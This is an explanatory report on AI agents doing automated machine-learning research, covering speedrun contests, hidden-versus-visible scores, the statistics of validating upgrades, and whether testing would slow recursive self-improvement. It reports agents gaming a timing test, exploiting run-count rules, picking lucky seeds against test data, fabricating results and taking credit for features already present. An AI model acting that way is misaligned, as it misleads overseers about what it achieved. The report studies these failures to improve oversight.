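A change can enter the public leaderboard for Karpathy's codebase, nanochat, only if it works in models of different depths. This rule guards against changes that help only the model their inventor tuned. Karpathy later told his agent to look for ideas in another public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, and a second round of autoresearch cut the training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

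### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible, all using the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. The Muon optimizer came out of this contest.

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the first 77 records. Four credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR considered all four real improvements, but none was especially original, and they looked much like recent human contributions. One of the agents also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

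Agents account for four of the 77 successes, but their success rate can't be calculated from the public record because it leaves out failed attempts, by people as well as agents. The record also does not show how much the agents' human partners contributed.

METR (2026) then ran its own test, in which it could see the failures. It used agents based on six different models, started each one from record 78, and gave it five days and a budget of up to $10,000, including the cost of chips. The agents could score their code as often as they liked. Afterwards METR took every version that an agent claimed as progress and reran it at least 40 times.

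The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The other four models made real gains, the largest of which were about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

Even these two models' gains had looked larger during the run. METR lists the five main changes each model made and the speedup each change seemed to give at the time. These speedups add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for GPT-5.5, so roughly a quarter of Opus 4.8's apparent gain and two-fifths of GPT-5.5's disappeared. Overlapping changes could explain some of the loss, but the winner's curse would produce the same pattern.

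METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the ten changes. The maintainer, who described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", would accept seven, though four of these seemed less likely to help other models. Of the other three, one had no effect and two were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. Without the rejected changes, the gains would fall to about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

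People's ideas often fail in this contest too. Two of its most prolific contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, which would cost around $2,500 in wages, but it considers this figure very uncertain.

### A stricter test with newer models

Newer models have done much better on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on this contest in 153 runs of up to eight days each. The baseline needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600.

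Prime Intellect made its test stricter after some agents in earlier experiments exploited the rules on how many runs to count. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. The company estimates that this leaves about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. If an agent submitted 50 recipes that only just missed the target, the chance of at least one false record would be about 5%.

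Claude Fable 5 reduced the step count to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are each model's best results, and an average run would have done worse, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

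The gains are very likely real for this small model, but they are weaker evidence that agents can discover something new. The agents had no internet access, yet all the winning techniques resembled already published methods, which the models may have learned about in training. METR found this kind of contamination when it started agents from a much older speedrun record.

Prime Intellect found that most models proposed similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after a single run, or attributed a crash to an idea when their own code had caused it. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalisation because of its own bugs. A count of false successes would not include these false rejections.

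Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three seeds, and did eight runs only when the result looked promising. They also rechecked old results after changing their methods. Opus 5 retested a hyperparameter it had set aside, and tuning it produced a record. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had contributed to its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless.

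In about 42 of some 100 runs, the agents found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gave slightly different results. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent could therefore detect smaller differences between two recipes with the same compute by comparing them on a shared seed.

A recipe can set a record even if some of its parts are useless or harmful. In earlier agent speedruns, Prime Intellect looked for such parts by removing one component at a time. The most thorough round, which also retuned some hyperparameters, improved the record by about 20 steps, and the company says some of the removed components had been doing harm. The agents had therefore accepted some harmful changes as improvements and built on them. This kind of pruning made up only about 5% of all runs.

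### Visible and hidden scores

An agent that can see its score may raise it in ways that do not help anywhere else. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark published in September 2026, measures this with 29 machine learning tasks. Agents work on each task for 24 hours and receive a validation score after every submission. The benchmark also scores their best submissions on hidden data.

Bespoke Labs averages both scores over the run and divides the difference by the larger average. If the visible score averages 0.60 and the hidden score 0.54, the gap is 10%. A gap does not prove that the agent has overfitted, since the hidden questions may be harder. But in one task, making a language model run faster on ordinary processors, Claude Fable 5.1's hidden score fell at a point where its visible score had improved.

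Much of the agents' progress carried over to the hidden data. On 22 of the tasks, Opus 5's average score on the hidden data rose from 0.44 after its first attempt to 0.59 at the end of the full run. On this scale, a trivial method scores about 0 and a strong reference solution scores about 0.5. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, improved only from 0.40 to 0.45.

Bespoke Labs used a language model to classify 200 rounds for each agent, and estimated that the share in which the agent only tuned existing settings ranged from 7% for Fable 5.1 to 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search can also tune settings, so Li and Talwalkar's comparison with random search is relevant here too. METR and Prime Intellect compared their agents with people and with one another, so their results do not show how much of the gain random tuning would have achieved.

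Agents can also raise a score by changing what the test measures. Claude Fable 5 did this in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in the least time. Its measured improvement on the existing record was about 22%. Researchers then removed the changes that affected the timing without making training more efficient. Over 200 runs, the remaining program improved on the record by 7.6%.

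About two-thirds of the apparent gain was therefore false, although the two figures come from slightly different timing methods. The remaining 7.6% still set a new record of 1.83 seconds, down from 1.98, so the result included a useful method despite the gaming. The main idea was to train on smaller images at first, which other researchers had done with larger image datasets but not in this contest.

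### Other datasets and a production model

Speedruns do not show whether an agent's idea would help with a different problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic. They gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong.

Each method's score was the fraction of the accuracy gap between the weak and strong models that it recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.75.

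Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total and could check their methods against the test data any number of times. They sometimes did this to pick random seeds that happened to score well.

The researchers then took two of the agents' ideas, developed on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and applied them to mathematics and programming. They allowed only the hyperparameters to change. The best idea worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

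The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but this time it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their adaptation caused the weak result, because the method needs to extract the model's existing preferences and they tried only one way of doing so.

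One failure isn't enough to estimate how often agents' ideas fail at that scale. But the ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with, and the researchers had trouble finding the same features elsewhere.

### False accounts of experiments

The false gains in METR's test came from noise, and rerunning the code could expose them. An agent can also misreport what it did. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, and they also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

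The finding shows that the agents misreported, but NDTV does not say how often. A developer of Agent Laboratory said that the findings were worth taking seriously and that people should oversee every stage of such a system's work.

Shah's team recommends that research agents keep logs of what they tried, what failed and what they reported. Readers could then see when a result was the best of several runs. They would not find every error this way, because an agent's explanation can be wrong even when its numbers are right. In one of its final reports for the image-classifier contest, Fable 5 took credit for several features that were already in its starting program.

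Agents also abandon good ideas too early. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute and model access. The human authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' proposed directions had impressed them, but the agents dismissed these after weak tests on poor or artificial data. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

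### Hit rates for ideas and for reported successes

The table separates attempts to find an improvement from checks on improvements that agents had already found.

| Experiment | Number tested | Number that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts to find an improvement** | | | |
| Autoresearch, according to Fortune | 700 experiments | 20 changes that sped up training | 3% |
| Autoresearch, according to BestHub | 276 experiments | 29 changes kept | 11% |
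| GPT-5.5 in METR's speedrun test | About 650 versions of the code | 4 changes the maintainer would accept | 0.6% |
| **Checks on reported improvements** | | | |
| METR's reruns | 6 models that seemed to make progress | 4 with a real gain | 67% |
| METR's review by the maintainer | 10 main changes by the two best models | 7 acceptable | 70% |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, new datasets | 4 combinations of idea and dataset | 3 that worked | 75% |
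| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, production model | 1 idea | 0 with a gain beyond noise | 0% |

The rates in the upper half depend on what counts as an attempt. Most of GPT-5.5's 650 versions combined the same few settings in different ways, so 0.6% greatly understates the share of its distinct ideas that worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents can finish nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but an agent can finish an experiment and find that the idea was useless.

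A success rate of 3% to 11% is not obviously worse than the 8–10% success rate of experiments by Airbnb's search team and Booking.com, though a proposed product change usually involves more thought than one edit to a training program.

The checks in the lower half are few and mostly cover work that researchers had selected as promising. An improvement also counts as a success in these checks even if it shrank. The two models whose gains vanished in METR's reruns were older than the two that did best, so false successes from noise may become less common as agents get better at repeating their experiments. Gaming may not become less common. In the image-classifier contest, Fable 5 set the only new record, but it also gamed the test more often than the two older models.

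## How much testing does one candidate upgrade need?

If one in ten candidate upgrades really helps, requiring each to pass two good independent tests is enough to make about 97% of accepted upgrades real improvements. For a model with about a billion parameters, each test takes about 6 training runs to detect a gain of 0.5 percentage points, and 28 to detect a gain of 0.2 points. Tests on larger models cost far more, and average scores are a poor way to detect rare faults in models of any size.

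### Two tests of 100 candidates

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate upgrades and 10 of them help, a share close to the success rates of product experiments at Booking.com and Airbnb. Suppose also that a change with no gain has a 5% chance of passing the test (a one-sided test at the 5% level), and that a helpful change has an 80% chance (the test's power).

On average, 8 of the 10 helpful changes pass, along with 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. So only 64% of the changes that pass are helpful, even though the test rejects 19 out of 20 useless ones.

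Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this argument about medical research. His formula for the share of positive findings that are true is:

share true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, here 10/90. α is the chance that a false one passes, and 1 − β is the power.

The developer then retests the 12.5 surviving changes with new training runs. About 6.4 helpful changes and 0.225 useless ones pass, so 97% of the accepted changes are real. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a quicker way to calculate this. Each unbiased pass multiplies the odds that a change is real by (1 − β)/α, which is 16 here. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 16 to 9 after one pass, and reach 256 to 9 after two.

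A system that accepted 50 changes at this standard would still adopt about 1.7 that bring no real gain. It would need to test about 755 candidates to find those 50, and it would reject more than a third of the helpful ones. These figures depend heavily on the base rate.

| Candidates that help | Real after one test | Real after two tests | Useless changes among 50 accepted after two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
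| 2% | 25% | 84% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 87% | 99% | 0.5 |

If 2% of candidate changes are real improvements, a third test would be worthwhile. It would raise the share of real improvements among the changes that pass to 99%, leaving about 0.6 useless changes among 50.

Repeating a weak test helps much less. With 20% power instead of 80%, requiring two passes would leave 0.4 helpful changes and 0.225 useless ones. Only 64% of the changes that passed would be real improvements, and the developer would have missed nearly all the helpful ones. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) found that a few replications greatly increase confidence in a finding, but only if each study has adequate power.

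The calculation makes two simplifications that critics have also pointed out in Ioannidis's model. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, argued that the model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. The calculation likewise counts a narrow pass and an overwhelming one equally, although the second is much better evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines the other simplification, which is to treat every hypothesis as either true or false. Real changes have effects of every size, so some of the "useless" acceptances would bring tiny gains and others would do slight harm.

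### How many runs a test takes

The number of training runs depends on the size of the gain and the noise floor. For each of the two methods, the standard formula is:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. z_α and z_β come from the bell curve, and are 1.645 for a 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. With these values, n is about 12.4 × σ²/δ².

Zhao and colleagues measured a σ of about 0.21 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters, and each run took eight accelerators about 16 hours, or 128 accelerator-hours. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points then takes 3 runs of each method, or 768 accelerator-hours in total. Because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes 14 runs of each method, or 3,584 accelerator-hours in total.

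The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is very small, because it treats σ as known. If the developer has to estimate σ from the same six runs, the power falls to about 77%, and getting above 80% takes a fourth run of each method.

Uncertainty about σ matters more, since Zhao and colleagues' three baseline runs are compatible with a σ anywhere from about 0.11 to 1.3 points. Over that range, detecting a half-point gain takes from 1 to 84 runs of each method. A developer should therefore measure σ thoroughly before testing any candidates, and can reuse that measurement for many of them.

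Few studies, even corporate ones, test this much. Zhao and colleagues tested four of their six apparent improvements with only one run each. Two more seeds for each of the four would have taken eight runs, or about 1,000 accelerator-hours, which was beyond their budget.

Most of the compute goes to candidates that fail. If the gains are 0.5 points, putting 100 candidates through the first test and an average of 12.5 through the second takes 675 runs, or about 105 for each real improvement accepted. If the gains are 0.2 points, it takes about 490 runs per real improvement accepted.

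Two stages still need fewer runs on average than one strict test. A single test with the same combined error rates would need about 62% more runs per candidate than the first stage alone. Adding the second stage takes only 12.5% more on average, because most candidates never reach it.

### When the second test repeats the first one's mistake

All of this assumes the two tests have independent errors. Suppose the developer trains the new method again for the second test but reuses the baseline runs from the first, which halves the compute needed. If those baseline runs were unlucky, the candidate will look too good in both tests. A useless change that passed the first test would have about a 24% chance of passing the second, instead of 5%. About 86% of accepted changes would be real improvements, so 50 acceptances would include about 7 useless changes instead of 1.7.

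Repeating a test helps even less when the test itself is flawed. Ioannidis's model includes a bias term, *u*, for the share of results that should have been negative but come out positive because of how researchers designed, analysed or reported the study. Suppose leaked test questions let one change in ten pass whether or not it helps. After the first test, 8.2 helpful changes and about 13 useless ones remain, so 39% are helpful. A second test with the same leak raises that share to 42%, compared with 91% for a second test without the leak. The second test should therefore use different questions and, if possible, different code, as well as new seeds.

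### Why the largest tests dominate the cost

Suppose a scaling ladder has three steps, which use 1, 30 and 1,000 units per test, and every test has the same error rates as before. For simplicity, assume the helpful changes help equally at every size.

| Step | Candidates tested | Cost per test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Medium | 12.5 | 30 | 375 |
| Large | 6.6 | 1,000 | 6,625 |

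The last step accounts for about 93% of the spending, although fewer than 7 of the 100 candidates reach it. The ladder accepts 5.1 real improvements for 7,100 units, or nearly 1,400 units per improvement.

Better small tests are worth the extra compute under these assumptions. If the first step passed 95% of helpful changes and only 1% of useless ones, it would need about two and a half times as much compute. But the ladder would then accept 6.1 real improvements instead of 5.1, using slightly less compute per improvement.

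Developers also have a strong reason to bundle changes for the last step. Running one large test on all the survivors together would cut the total from 7,100 units to 1,475. Karpathy tested a bundle when he applied his agent's 20 changes to a larger model all at once.

Developers can't tell from a bundle's score which changes helped and which hurt. Suppose five changes each add 0.4 points, one does nothing, and one lowers the score by 0.6 points. The bundle gains 1.4 points and passes easily, but it would gain 2.0 without the harmful change. A single change that makes training collapse, as HybridNorm did at three billion parameters, would also lead the developer to reject the good changes bundled with it.

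Changes can also interfere with each other. In Zhao and colleagues' retest at 1.2 billion parameters, Selective Attention alone gained 0.4 points and QK-Norm alone gained 0.5, but together they gained only 0.2. Most of these results come from single runs, and the differences are about as large as the noise, so this example doesn't prove that the two changes interfered.

The developer could look for the harmful change by removing the seven changes one at a time, but that would take seven more large tests, more in total than testing each change separately from the start. Separating the effects in smaller models takes less compute. Statisticians do this with factorial designs, in which each run includes a different combination of changes. Eight runs can measure seven changes as precisely as 32 runs that test them one by one against a shared baseline, provided that the effects simply add up.

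When tests take few resources, a developer can test each change separately instead of in a bundle. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model. The system changes one component at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, so any difference is easier to attribute to that component. It also records each accepted edit so that developers can undo it.

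### Faults too rare to change an average

An upgrade can improve a model's average score and still introduce a dangerous fault. For example, it might cause an agent to delete important files in one task out of 10,000. If the agent fails those tasks and nothing else changes, its average score falls by 0.01 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of the noise between seeds in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and too small to detect with any reasonable number of training runs.

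Developers have to look for such faults directly, and finding none is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fault occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a fault | Upper limit on the rate |
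|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A system that passes 30,000 trials could still delete important files 100 times a day if it handles a million tasks a day. The trials have to resemble real use, and 30,000 variations on one request are not 30,000 independent trials. Trials of the previous version count towards the new one only if the developer has another reason to believe the upgrade left the relevant behavior unchanged. Deliberately searching for situations that trigger a fault can find it much faster, but a failed search does not give an upper limit on how often the fault occurs.

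### Statistical rules for accepting self-modifications

The strictest formal rule proposed for systems that modify themselves comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful. Such a proof is rarely possible for a neural network, because developers learn what a change does mainly by running the network.

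*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system can use any data to propose a candidate, but must then freeze it and compare it with the current version on newly drawn test cases. Each test uses part of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, one schedule allows a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, so the system has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

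The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- Each test must remain valid even though earlier results influenced the choice of candidate.
- The measure of success must stay the same.
- The system must be unable to alter the test, the test data or the record of its error budget.

The guarantee also covers only the average score. Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit the risk of catastrophic losses.

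In 2,000 simulated runs on a small numerical problem where the true effect of every change could be calculated, quick screening alone accepted at least one non-improving change 76.5% of the time. The full method never did, which puts an upper limit of about 0.19% on its true rate. It also produced a slightly better final system, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full method, so the shared budget brought no visible benefit.

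The shrinking allowances also make real improvements harder to accept. In one simulated case with a limit of 512 observations, a change with a modest real gain had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only 4.6% at the level for the tenth test. More data can make up for this. Under a conservative formula from Wu and colleagues, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,800 paired evaluations at the 5% level and about 3,300 at the tenth test's level. The much stricter level therefore requires less than twice as many evaluations, whereas detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many.

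The amount of testing also depends on what the system is adopting. A finished model needs only new test questions, while a training method needs new training runs because its results vary with the seed. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the first case with an image classifier. Training and checking six candidate models took about 2.3 hours, and comparing two of them with their predecessors on 25,000 images each took about a minute in total. The system accepted the first, which was 11.9 points better, and rejected the second, whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on the new images. These comparisons tested only those particular models, so they don't show whether the same training settings would work again.

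*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the error for each candidate instead of the whole run. The test works like a series of bets with a starting stake of 1. The stake grows by half each time only the candidate answers a question correctly, and shrinks by half each time only the old version does. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, while a clearly better one can pass after winning eight of these bets in a row.

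ZayxShawn compared the betting test with a simple rule that keeps every change that raises the score on 40 reused questions. When no large improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them failed to help on new questions. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. These experiments used small models and changed only their prompts. The betting test's guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so it permits many errors in a long run.

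*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a middle course, a method called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. The paper compares several rules on agents that revised their own harnesses over 30 rounds. The table averages the results over three sets of tasks and two language models.

| Rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that did not help |
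|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| ZayxShawn | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, better of two versions | 2.8 | 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' method were safe mainly because they accepted only three changes between them. TRUST's advantage over the simplest rule is small, and the simplest rule gained more in two of the six settings. TRUST's clearer benefit is stability, since the simplest rule lost an average of 5 points at some stage of each run, while TRUST lost almost nothing.

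TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by 10 points or more. It also assumes that reusing test questions inflates a harmful change's score by no more than about 2 points, and Gao and colleagues have no way to estimate the actual inflation from data.

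An average can also hide losses on tasks the system used to handle well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the gains on failed tasks to outweigh the largest loss its test allows on the others. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the test allows an average change of 2 points on the tasks it already solves. That change could lower the overall score by up to 80% of 2, or 1.6 points, so improvements on the failed tasks must add more than 1.6 points to the overall score.

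This rule eventually blocks all progress. An agent that already succeeds 98.5% of the time can gain at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the loss the test allows for. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the success rate at which progress stops, but the remaining gains are smaller and take more testing to verify.

Another approach is to restrict what the system can change. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, keeps the language model fixed and permits changes only to its harness and a small add-on that steers the model. Out of 52 programming tasks, the method solved four more with one strong model and five more with another. That is weak evidence of a gain, because even four wins and no losses would happen by luck one time in 16. Wu and colleagues also restrict the system, but they do so because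 passing a test would no longer be evidence of an improvement if the system could rewrite that test.

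## Would this testing slow a self-improving system much?

Testing would probably stop a self-improving system from advancing as fast as it could produce ideas. Progress could still be faster than in the past. Developers already test their changes, yet Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace in a year, largely with help from AI. The main disagreement is whether a developer's experiments must grow along with its largest models.

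### How testing limits a development cycle

Suppose a developer takes 100 days to produce each new version of its model, and spends 60 of them testing changes. AI systems then make all the other work, such as proposing ideas and writing code, ten times faster. The other 40 days shrink to 4, so the cycle takes 64 days and is about 1.6 times faster. If *s* is the share of the cycle spent on testing, the formula is:

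speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/10)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on *s*.

| Share spent on testing | Other work 10 times faster | Other work takes no time | Other work 10 times faster, testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If testing originally took 60% of the time, doing all the other work instantly would raise the speedup only from 1.6 to 1.7, while halving the testing time would raise it to 2.9.

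The formula assumes that testing and other work never overlap. If the developer prepares the next changes while models with the last ones train, testing may already determine the length of the cycle. The cycle would then stay at 60 days when the other work became faster. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of testing, but a system with ten times as many ideas needs ten times as many first tests to try them all.

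### How much of AI research consists of experiments

The 60% is only an illustration, and the available figures are shares of compute or money rather than days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, defined as any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product, which includes more than tests of candidate upgrades.

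In July 2026, METR reported that experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of its agents' runs in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. Even if the agents' reasoning had been free, those runs would have cost only 10–30% less. METR thinks its agents used chips wastefully, so a better setup might lower experiments' share of the cost.

METR also proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. An agent is better value than a person only below that budget. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons of zero to $3,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their budgets included the cost of experiments, while the estimate for people was almost entirely wages.

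METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the largest speedup its agents reached in the speedrun. A shortage of good ideas apparently held the agents back more than the cost of testing did. But a speedrun model trains in under two minutes. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows how well a new pretraining method works in a leading model. Improvements to how a finished model runs can be much cheaper to check.

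### Whether research labor can replace compute

A system with many ideas but little compute might need fewer experiments if it designed them better. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. Extra labor can make up for fixed compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits research, however much labor a developer adds.

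Suppose labor and compute start equally important, and labor then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort grows by a factor of 4.6 if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, by a factor of 1.8 if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could examine how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute.

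The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58 when raw compute is treated as the input to research, which implies that labor can replace compute fairly easily. The estimate falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the input is instead the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute itself became cheaper.

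Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data on research compute are weak. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate implies a research-to-training ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may define research differently.

The estimated elasticities would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but they could change if the true ratio varied over time. In the second version, the fixed ratio also means every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes from changes in headcount and is weak evidence of how companies used research compute.

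*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute mixed. The paper says better software alone probably could not cause runaway progress if the necessary experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether the experiments do need more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Developers already test their changes, so measurements of their progress already reflect any slowdown from testing. Of the arguments that testing would slow a self-improving system only a little, this is the only one with much direct evidence from leading developers.

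In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

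The agents were much better at monitoring a test than at setting one up. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 29% of those that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

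People also still came up with most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on safety and later stages of training credited people with every central idea for both models.

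These are researchers' own accounts, and people may underrate or overrate a tool's contribution. Some said agents lacked "research taste", which includes judging which ideas are worth testing. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find compute scarcer than labor. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but researchers' actual use of chips also suggests that compute is scarce. In its September report, OpenAI said that new security restrictions had cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by about 85% of the amount freed, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

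This help had a modest effect on OpenAI's measured pace. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the company's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own index shows the field improving by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so the 17% gap may mean little.

Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI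 safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If everything except a fixed part of the cycle became 12 times faster, an overall speedup of 1.9 would mean that the fixed part had taken about 48% of the original cycle. If everything else became only 4 times faster, the fixed part would have taken about 37%. The fixed part would include testing and anything else that AI had not made faster. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

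METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The benchmark index also favors tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

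Past progress also depended on growing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. A system improving itself on a fixed set of chips would not get the extra tests that this growth allowed. Its agents would also compete with its experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

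### Ways to reduce the delay

The other arguments for a small slowdown rest mostly on reasoning, with little measurement at leading developers.

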